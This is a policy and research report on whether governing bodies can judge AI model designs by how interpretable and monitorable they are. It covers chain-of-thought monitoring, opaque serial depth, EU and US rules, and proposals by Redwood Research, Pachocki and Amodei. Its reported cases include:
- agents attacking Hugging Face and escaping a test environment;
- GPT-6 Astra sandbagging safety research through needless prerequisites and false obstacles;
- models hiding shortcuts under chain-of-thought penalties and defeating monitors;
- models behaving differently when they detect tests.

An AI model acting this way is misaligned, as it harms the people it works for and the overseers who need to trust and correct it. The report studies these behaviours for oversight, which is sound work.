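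A probe needs only lists of numbers and labelled examples, so researchers can train one on almost any neural network. It is harder to decide which numbers to read and whether they mean the same thing each time. State-space models, for instance, carry information forward in a running summary of the text, much like the recurrent blocks described earlier. Reviewers could probe that summary, but methods that trace which earlier tokens a transformer's attention drew on would not work on a model without attention.

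In a looped transformer, a layer's activations might mean something different on each pass. One of Anthropic's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, uses a single formula for each layer to convert activations into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that also uses one formula per layer. Before relying on such a tool, a reviewer would have to check whether one formula worked for every loop, and check again if the developer later allowed more loops.

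Text diffusion models can produce many more activations to inspect than ordinary transformers. With 48 rounds of revision, DiffusionGemma produces 12,288 sets of activations at each layer for a block of 256 tokens, compared with 256 sets for an ordinary transformer. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain each set, so a full explanation of one layer could run to about 6 million tokens per block. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already consider it impractical to read every token of an ordinary transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reviewers would have to sample, as they did in the blackmail test, and could miss the few activations that mattered.

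A design's special features can also make a model easier to inspect. Engels and colleagues could read DiffusionGemma's blends of likely tokens fairly directly, and ordinary transformers do not have these blends. A governing body therefore should not assume that a new architecture is harder to inspect just because existing tools do not fit it.

The approving body could instead make the developer show that reviewers can inspect the design. The developer would train a small model of the new design and an ordinary transformer of similar ability, then plant the same behaviours in copies of both by the same method. Some copies would have nothing planted in them, to test how often investigators reported behaviours that weren't there. Outside investigators would get equal time with each design and any tools the developer had built for it. If they found the planted behaviours in 50% of the transformers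 and 20% of the new models, the body would have reason to refuse the new design or to limit its use until better tools existed. The planting method must be the same for both designs because success rates in AuditBench varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models.

Such a test would depend on the developer's cooperation, since most internal tools need access to weights and activations. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire's researchers analyse the internals of its models. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic is assessing the monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before it uses them in training. A governing body could ask to see those assessments while the design is still easy to change. It would have to repeat the test on the full-sized model, because tools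 that work on a small model may fail on a large one.

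## What can be judged before deployment

As a model moves from design to public release, a governing body has more evidence about it, but more is lost if the body stops it. An experiment with planted behaviours can take place between these two stages, because it can start with a small trained model.

### Six points at which to stop

| Stage | Evidence available | Cost of stopping | What can still change |
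|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Code, training plan, depth calculation | Some engineers' time | Everything |
| Small prototype | Tests on a small trained model | One small training run | The design, the training plan and the final size |
| Full training | Saved versions of the model, training records | The computing power used so far, which grows every week | Data and rewards; the developer can also return to an earlier version |
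| Internal deployment | Records of real work inside the company | The whole training run, and the work that staff now do with the model | Further training, access and monitoring; a new design means starting again |
| Public release | Use by outsiders, including uses nobody planned | Lost income and stranded customers; nobody can recall published weights | Safeguards and settings |
| Later modification | Comparison with the approved version | Often just the new feature | Memory, tools, text length and weights |

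A review just before public release would come too late to prevent harm that a model does from inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. By then, OpenAI's models had already been misbehaving on its own servers for two months, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* (2026).

Internal use gives the most realistic evidence of these stages before release, but someone has to read the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI invited three investigators from METR, a research non-profit. They could not have gone through the records by hand in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They were not confident that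 they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

An automated monitor can perform worse when it has more to read. The AI Security Institute ran a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Plausible reasoning may have made the actions look less suspicious, but OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records.

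People find some faults only by working with a model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one example. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra adding needless prerequisites to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then built a test with matched coding tasks. Astra met about 16% of the hidden criteria when the instructions presented a task as capabilities research, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic. Still, a reviewer who ran only the standard tests would probably have missed the underperformance.

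Companies can stop at this stage. Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced model after it escaped from a test environment on 20 September 2026. But a developer may already be using the model by then. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon ten days later, and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* (2026) reports that its engineers were already using the model every day to debug and to move large bodies of code. Google released Argon first to trusted cybersecurity specialists, so few people would lose access if Google withdrew it while outside evidence came in.

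### The argument against early approval

A sceptic could argue that a body cannot approve designs at all, because approval requires a tested link between what reviewers inspect and how the product later behaves. An architecture does not determine how interpretable the trained model will be, so a design review cannot certify interpretability.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that no such link exists for any neural network, even a fully trained one. They compare AI with cars and drugs. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because

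force = mass × acceleration

and a car that stops from a lower speed decelerates less. For many drugs, the dose is the patient's weight multiplied by an amount per kilogram, so results from patients of one weight are a guide to later patients of similar weight. Both rules simplify, but they give regulators a reason to expect that untested cases will resemble the tested ones.

Neural networks have no such rule. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy with six requests, three dangerous and three safe. All the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refused any request containing "help" would handle all six correctly, but might later give bomb-building instructions to a child who left the word out. A larger test would remove this shortcut but could leave others that the regulator had not thought of.

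They conclude that regulators should judge how a model is used and ignore its internals, beyond the fact that it is a neural network. Where a malfunction would be too dangerous, as in medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee the model and be responsible for the result, however well the model scored. Products with tolerable risks, such as games and spam filters, would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes. Reviewing architectures would be pointless under this scheme because all neural networks share the problem.

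This asks for more theory than approval needs. A regulator can also link tests to later behaviour by sampling. Suppose 3,000 requests drawn at random from a product's real use produce no dangerous answer. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%

so the rate is probably lower, whatever the model is like inside. The FDA relied on a sample of patients in a similar way when it authorised the eye-disease program IDx-DR.

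Sampling stops working if the use changes or if people search for requests that break the model. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that it also fails if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes the same test. A chatbot faces all three problems, and at 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 failures. Stanovsky and colleagues' pessimism seems justified for general-purpose models but overdone for a program with a single, stable use. Approval does need a tested link, but a theory of cause and effect is only one way to get it.

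### The same design, more silent shortcuts

There is better evidence that architecture does not determine legibility. DeepSeek's two models shared a design but differed greatly in legibility, and in October 2026 Google described a case in which training made a model less candid. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) covers this case, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail.

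Developers often penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a monitor that counted them would have shown a large improvement. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

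If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 were silent. By the end there would have been 1,260 shortcuts, about 459 of them silent.

In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The penalized run was small and was not used in any product, and even at the end the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. But a design review could not have predicted the decline, because the mistake was in the training.

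A governing body could approve the training plan together with the design. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) suggests that such a plan might limit training pressure on the chain of thought. Light pressure produced more capable and better-aligned agents, but agents under strong pressure learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

But developers do not always follow their plans. OpenAI discovered that in some training runs, the programs that score a model's work could read its chain of thought. OpenAI found little sign that this had damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) mostly agrees with its analysis. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*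 (2026).

Reviewers also cannot easily predict how much harm such a mistake will do. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (2026) describes earlier experiments as inconsistent, with some models learning to obscure their reasoning under pressure and others staying legible. A sound training plan can also start from a damaged model. Redwood Research warns that if one model has learned to hide its reasoning and a developer uses its chains of thought to start off the next, the new model could partly inherit the habit. A reviewer would therefore need records of the actual training run and of the models that supplied its starting material.

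### Excluding a design without certifying a model

A design review can still support the weaker claim that a design permits too much hidden reasoning. An approval body can refuse a model on this ground without predicting how training will turn out, because the design's opaque serial depth limits the length of the hidden calculation whatever weights the model learns. A design that passes this review may still produce a model that is hard to interpret.

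The limit applies to the number of steps, and it is harder to say what a model could do within them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw on results about how the depth a problem requires grows with its size, but these do not show whether a particular plan for sabotage would fit into 5,000 steps. Some practical evidence supports the general idea. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon could often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it had a reason to, but that this hurt its performance on hard tasks.

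A body that judged designs by depth would approve a shallow design whose developer then made it illegible through training, as happened with R1-Zero. It could also refuse a design like DiffusionGemma's, which turned out to be more readable than its depth suggested. Later tests can catch the first mistake but not the second, because a refused design never produces a model to test. When it approves a design, the body should therefore state only that the design may go to training, since the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the model will be interpretable.

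Sheffield and colleagues recommend their measure, NLS depth, as a complement to tests of monitorability and of what a model can do without a chain of thought. Those tests require a trained model, but it can be smaller than the full-sized one.

### What a prototype can predict

If a design looked too deep, its developer could ask to train a small version. The body would then have to decide how much to trust the results. The DiffusionGemma study gives several reasons for caution, even though its findings were favourable.

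A small model may be too weak or too well behaved to produce the cases a reviewer most wants to see. Engels and colleagues ran one test of whether a monitor could catch misconduct, but DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it, so they learned nothing from it about how visible the model's misconduct would be. They also left out five intervention tests because at least one of the two models compared hardly reacted to the intervention.

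Prototypes may also be readable only because they haven't been trained long enough to become unreadable. Engels and colleagues expect that models would need a lot of further training to stop reasoning in human language. They also attribute part of DiffusionGemma's transparency to a component that keeps the numbers passed between rounds close to those for real words. Heavy training that rewarded only correct answers might undo this. A prototype without such training would be a poor guide to a full model that had it.

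Prototypes at several sizes would be more informative than a single prototype. Suppose a developer trains a looped model and an ordinary one at three sizes, with the same proportion of reinforcement learning as it plans for the full model. The looped model's monitorability score is 0.02 lower at 1 billion weights, 0.05 lower at 4 billion and 0.09 lower at 16 billion. This widening gap would be a good reason to refuse approval, and testing only the smallest pair would have missed it. If the gap stayed at 0.02, the body could let training go ahead and test again at agreed points.

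Bad results from a prototype should usually carry more weight than good ones, because if a small model's reasoning is already hidden, the design allows hidden reasoning. But bad results are not conclusive either, since further training can reverse an effect, as it did with the full-bandwidth transformer's shorter reasoning.

### Tests that the model recognises

A full-sized model may be capable enough to recognise a test. OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Exame reports that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These figures leave out any suspicions the models didn't write down.

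A model can behave worse when it suspects a test, though people usually worry that it will behave better. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded work. With ordinary users it behaved no worse than the normal version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things when the instructions mentioned a grade and the grader was clearly visible.

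A test can therefore overstate a danger as well as hide it. Reviewers could measure the effect by giving a model the same tasks with and without signs that it is being graded. If it misbehaved in 2% of the runs that looked like tests and 6% of those that looked like ordinary work, 6% would be the better estimate for deployment. That estimate might still be too low, because the model could have recognised some of the disguised tests without writing that it had. Records of internal use avoid most of this difficulty, but an approving body can get them only by letting the company use the model first.

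### Changes after approval

A developer can change a model after it is approved, and some small changes have large effects. Google raised Argon's maximum output from 64,000 tokens to 1 million. The same change would add only about 32 steps to the smallest Gemma 3 model's depth of roughly 4,500. But it could multiply the depth by nearly 16 in a design with ordinary recurrent blocks, where the unread path runs from token to token. An approval based on depth should therefore state the highest settings it covers, including the text length and the number of loops.

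Letting a model keep plain-text notes as memory does not change its opaque serial depth. If the model stores activations instead, its design no longer limits that depth. One could still calculate a limit by counting every time the model has run, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it would be too high to give any assurance. An approving body could therefore allow plain-text notes without a new review but treat stored activations as a new design.

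Developers can also change a design without changing the weights. Sheffield and colleagues point out that whether a token counts as readable may depend on what happens to it afterwards. For example, a developer could make an approved model reason with blends of several words instead of single words, and Sheffield and colleagues would then no longer count its output as readable.

Adding tools or further training doesn't change a model's depth but can invalidate the results of other tests. A model that gains internet access can do harm it couldn't do before, even if it sends and receives only ordinary text. More reinforcement learning can make the reasoning less candid, as it did in Google's small run. After either change, the behaviour and monitorability tests would need repeating. A body could agree in advance which changes require which tests, much as the FDA does with its change control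 plans.

Reviewers may need to reassess even an unchanged model when tests improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its chain of thought, but as Cheng points out, nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. Developers could keep approved models available to reviewers, who would run new tests on them and reopen an approval if the results were bad enough.

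## Rules and proposals for advanced AI models

The European Union probably has the most detailed law on advanced AI models. It requires developers to document each model's architecture, but they don't need permission to release the model. Regulators can later restrict it or take it off the market, but poor interpretability alone is not a sufficient reason under the law. Several proposals would create stronger powers to stop a model, mostly because of its capabilities rather than poor interpretability.

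### What European law gives users and applicants

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and border control. Under Article 13, the developer must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement is closer to explainability than to interpretability. A bank could use a large neural network and still comply if its staff could make sense of each score, even if nobody knew how the network computed it.

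Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the developer does this without an outside body. The Act sets no test of whether users can interpret an output, so a developer might rely on a SHAP chart, despite evidence that such charts can mislead.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that made the decision for an explanation. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

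The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The duties would apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Refused applicants already have a similar right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that the firm behind the check had to explain intelligibly how it had used the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company can often give such an explanation for an opaque model by running it again with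 altered inputs, so the ruling does not force anyone to use a simpler one.

### What a developer must tell the AI Office

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation that covers the architecture, the number of weights, the main design choices and the reasons for those choices. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

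The Act imposes further duties on models with systemic risk, meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As a rough guide, training takes six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 100 billion weights × 20 trillion tokens = 1.2 × 10^25

If the developer looped all the layers four times, training would take about four times as many operations. A looped model could therefore reach the threshold with about a quarter of the weights of an ordinary model, but the threshold would not distinguish between the two.

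Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that follows the Code sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report outlines the model's architecture and explains how the model differs from the company's earlier ones.

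Companies must also report developments that could change the risks from other models, including new architectures that substantially improve capability or efficiency, and information about whether safeguards still work. The Code's example is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the Code turns this request into a filing to the AI Office.

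OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra should therefore cover its reduced monitorability. But the Code does not set a method for measuring legibility or require companies to report opaque serial depth, so two companies could describe similar declines in ways the Office could not compare.

The Office cannot refuse a model before release on this ground or any other. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request access to the source code. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

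The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. An illegible chain of thought would probably not be enough by itself. But the Code lists loss of control among the main systemic risks, and officials could argue that unreadable reasoning makes that risk worse. Suppose a developer's agents broke out of a test environment and its staff could not work out why from the chain of thought. The Commission would then have a much stronger case for restricting the model than a low monitorability score alone would give it.

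### Audits and filings elsewhere

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. They must also report certain incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers can only report deception they notice, so they might file fewer reports about models that are hard to monitor.

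President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, it emphasises self-regulation. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors could provide independent evidence about architecture, but the Accord has no legal force to stop a release.

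China's system is closer to approval. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies whose services could influence public opinion to file the type of algorithm and an assessment of its safety. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must also pass a security assessment, in practice before launch. Under official technical guidance from 2024, companies had to ask a model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The questions mostly checked for forbidden content, so a model could pass even if nobody could follow its reasoning.

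### Public reporting of opaque reasoning

Redwood Research's proposal deals more directly with architecture than the other proposals for new rules. Redwood published it a week after OpenAI released Astra. Under the proposal, companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, but no outsider could veto a design.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research would also have them cover prototypes that a company uses only for research, because a design is easier to drop before the company has fully scaled it up. Each report would give the depth of the models that staff use most and the greatest depth of any model in significant use.

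If a company reported that its main models were 1.5 times as deep as a named open model, and that another model was 400 times as deep, the public would learn that the company was developing a model capable of much longer latent reasoning, but not how the design worked. The company would have to publish how it calculates depth and apply the same method to open models, so that a change of method could not make its own models look shallower.

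An outside evaluator would check the figures, but would not necessarily see the architecture. Redwood suggests that interviews with employees could be enough if they also had a way to alert the evaluator to false reports. This would protect trade secrets, though the evaluator would depend on what employees knew and were willing to disclose. The interviews would still be better evidence than an unchecked public statement like OpenAI's about Astra's depth.

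Redwood also wants each company to publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning. The policy would identify the designs that worry the company and the test results that would show such a design was acceptable. It would also explain how the company weighs monitorability against performance. Companies would disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to such designs, so that outsiders could object before a design was ready.

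To test a design, experimenters would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful one that it had to keep secret, and see how often monitors caught it. They would also examine misbehaviour from real use and look for the largest steps of reasoning the model had not written down.

In another test, auditors would diagnose a model with a known fault. A complete diagnosis would cover what the model does wrong, its motive, the situations that trigger the behaviour and the training that caused it. This standard is much higher than AuditBench's.

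The weakness of Redwood's scheme is that each company would write its own policy. A company could announce that it would accept any loss of monitorability for a 5% improvement in performance, and still comply fully. Customers, employees and legislators would at least know about the choice. A government could also later turn the reported figures into legal limits, which would be much harder if every company still kept the depth of its models secret.

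### Limits that wait for better monitoring

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed slowing development until researchers can monitor models better. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, he describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking how alignment training carries over to new situations, but writes that the company can rely on this monitoring less and less.

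He attributes this to several changes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Models are also getting better at controlling their chains of thought and at solving problems without them.

Pachocki wants to turn companies' voluntary safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks he names mainly link safeguards to dangerous capabilities. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress, but does not define a minimum level of monitorability.

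Three days after Pachocki's essay, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was seeking mandatory, "capability-based" national rules. Under such rules, a model's ability to break into computer systems might trigger a review, but an opaque design probably would not unless Congress added a separate test.

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The calculation starts with the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

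loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and perplexity is e^loss, if the logarithms are natural ones. Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Its loss would be about 0.83 and its perplexity about 2.3, so on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models with a loss below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A limit on loss would therefore be a precaution against abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

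Developers would promise not to go below an agreed loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a defined milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave no figure or date for the first limit. The milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. However, International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

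A usable milestone would need numerical thresholds. For example, developers might have to show that auditors could find 90% of planted behaviours while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of harmless models. The best tools in AuditBench succeeded only 58% of the time, so the first limit could remain in place for some time.

Developers could pass the limit once researchers reached an interpretability milestone, but the limit itself would not distinguish readable models from opaque ones. It would treat an ordinary transformer and a heavily looped model the same way if they had the same loss. Researchers might also reach the milestone with ordinary transformers and then find that their monitor failed on a new design, so the agreement would need to require a new test whenever an architecture changed substantially.

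Perplexity has several other problems as a limit, and Mint's *Explained* lists some that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies use different data, and perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. No one knows how low the loss can go, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that minimum, a small improvement in loss could represent a large gain in ability.

The average loss per token also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. If a short passage has a total loss of 3, the average is 1 when the passage is split into three tokens and 0.75 when it is split into four. A developer could therefore stay above the limit by using longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix most of this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

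A perplexity limit would also leave out anything a model gains from later training or from writing a chain of thought. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss might have permitted most of the progress made in those years.

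Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap for open models. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, a combined score on many benchmarks rose 52% as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%) as it did for the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this would apply to closed models, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into later training.

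This could make models easier or harder to monitor. Developers might improve their models more through longer written reasoning, which OpenAI has found easier to monitor. But they might also use much more reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, which made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read.

### Government power to stop a model

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants laws that would let the government stop a model before release. His September plan asked AI companies to give outside evaluators continuing access. It also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he hoped the extra time would help with interpretability research, among other things.

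In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he sets out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test advanced models, and the government could block any that it considered unsafe.
- Evaluators would work inside companies, with access similar to an employee's.
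- Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- Authorities could stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. It would let reviewers study a finished model before its developer relied on it for research, but would not necessarily stop staff from using the model for other work. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, which is much shorter than the period Amodei proposes.

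Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". But the decisions he proposes concern risk, safety and whether safeguards have kept up with capabilities. Interpretability could count as one of those safeguards, though a developer could also argue that other measures, such as limiting a model's internet access, made up for a lack of interpretability.

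Under the proposals, someone would have to define an acceptable risk assessment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He writes that Anthropic has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. If a regulator only checked that each required heading was present, a company could describe its monitoring at length without showing that the monitoring worked.

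Amodei wants existing liability rules to continue even for companies that follow the new law, so passing the review would not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter standards in most areas. By contrast, the US FDA's strictest form of approval shields makers of medical devices from many claims under state law. An AI developer without such protection would still have a financial reason to look for faults that the reviewers had missed.

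Congress may soon consider rules for advanced AI models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. But Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI and could veto a bill.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, shows how a government could obtain the necessary information. The bill would have the Department of Energy test models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The department could ask the developer for the code, training data, weights and architecture details. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

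The bill would let developers release a model only if they take part in the programme, but it sets no pass mark for interpretability. The tests would focus on dangers such as loss of control. The department would also use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, which could include licensing. Officials could then study several architectures before deciding what to require, though developers could release some models built on them in the meantime.

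The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would go further by permanently outlawing superintelligent AI and leaving approval to a new department. Casar says the ban targets AI "too powerful for humans to control". Because the limit is on power, interpretability would matter only as evidence about control. Regulators could reject a well-understood model that people could not control, and a weak model might be legal even if it were completely opaque.

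### Licences and mathematical proof

In *When code isn't law* (2024), Judge, Nitzberg and Russell argue that regulators cannot check today's neural networks against a rule as they would check ordinary engineering, because a network's behaviour emerges from training rather than from a specification. They propose giving authority to one expert agency, which would license systems, require disclosures about models and training data, and be able to intervene quickly. The regime would include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system always meets a stated requirement.

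A small example shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a lender wants a guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. Its network takes income x and debt y and computes

h₁ = max(0, 2x − y)

h₂ = max(0, x − 3y)

score = 3h₁ + h₂

When x rises and y stays the same, neither h₁ nor h₂ can fall, because x has a positive weight in both. Both also have positive weights in the score, so the score cannot fall either. This proves that the model meets the requirement for every possible applicant, without running it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP cannot reliably answer the same question for networks in general.

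The proof depends on the signs of a few weights. A developer could design an architecture that keeps those weights from becoming negative, so the guarantee would hold however training turned out. A governing body could approve such a design for this one property before seeing a trained model. Most other reasons for approving an architecture early are weaker, because they rely on properties that training can undo.

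Useful requirements are hard to write in this form. "A higher income never lowers the score" translates easily into mathematics, but "the model never helps anyone plan an attack" does not. Even if people agreed on a definition, a proof for a leading language model would have to cover an enormous number of possible conversations. Judge and colleagues therefore want governments to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into architectures that allow such proofs.

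Formal verification also does not require interpretability. A computer could check a proof about a network with millions of weights even if no person could follow the network's calculation. That might be enough for a safety requirement. But a borrower who was refused a loan would still not know why, and a reviewer could not rely on the proof for any behaviour the requirement left out.

### Which proposals would judge understanding

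The table separates proposals by whether people's ability to understand or monitor AI would affect the decision.

| Proposal | Part played by understanding or monitoring | Who decides | Main evidence | If the standard is not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's reporting scheme | Central | The company, under a published policy | Opaque serial depth, monitorability tests | Public criticism; no veto |
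| Pachocki's shared limits | Decides when developers may pass a limit | Developers, by agreement | Perplexity and an undefined monitoring milestone | Developers stay above the agreed loss |
| Pachocki's safety bars | Part of the case for them, with no stated minimum | Auditors, agencies or international bodies | Confidence in safety | Development slows or stops |
| Amodei's principles | Possible safeguard, with no separate test | Government, helped by licensed testers | Risk assessments, safety tests | Government can block training or deployment |
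| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No separate test | Department of Energy runs the tests | Tests for dangerous behaviour | Fines for not taking part; no pass mark |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No separate test | A new department | Whether AI is too powerful to control | Prohibition |
| Judge and colleagues' licensing | Proof of behaviour can replace it | One expert agency | Disclosures, formal verification | The agency can withhold a licence |

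Amodei's scheme includes the power to refuse a model but has no measure of architecture. A legislature could add that power to Redwood's scheme, which lacks it but has the most precise measure of architecture. The law could require a special review for any model more than twice as deep as a named open model, and let the government block the model if monitors did too badly in the tests.

Amodei's fifth principle could accommodate this with little change, because monitoring is a safeguard. A developer whose new design weakened chain-of-thought monitoring would have to show that another safeguard caught the same misbehaviour. The rule would also need to cover ordinary transformers, because their reasoning can become harder to monitor even when their depth doesn't increase.

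## Whether a governing body could carry out the review

A reviewer needs to see a new design to judge whether people can understand it, but developers keep their designs secret. The reviewer also needs expert staff, independence from the developer and the power to refuse the model. No existing body has all of these for advanced AI models.

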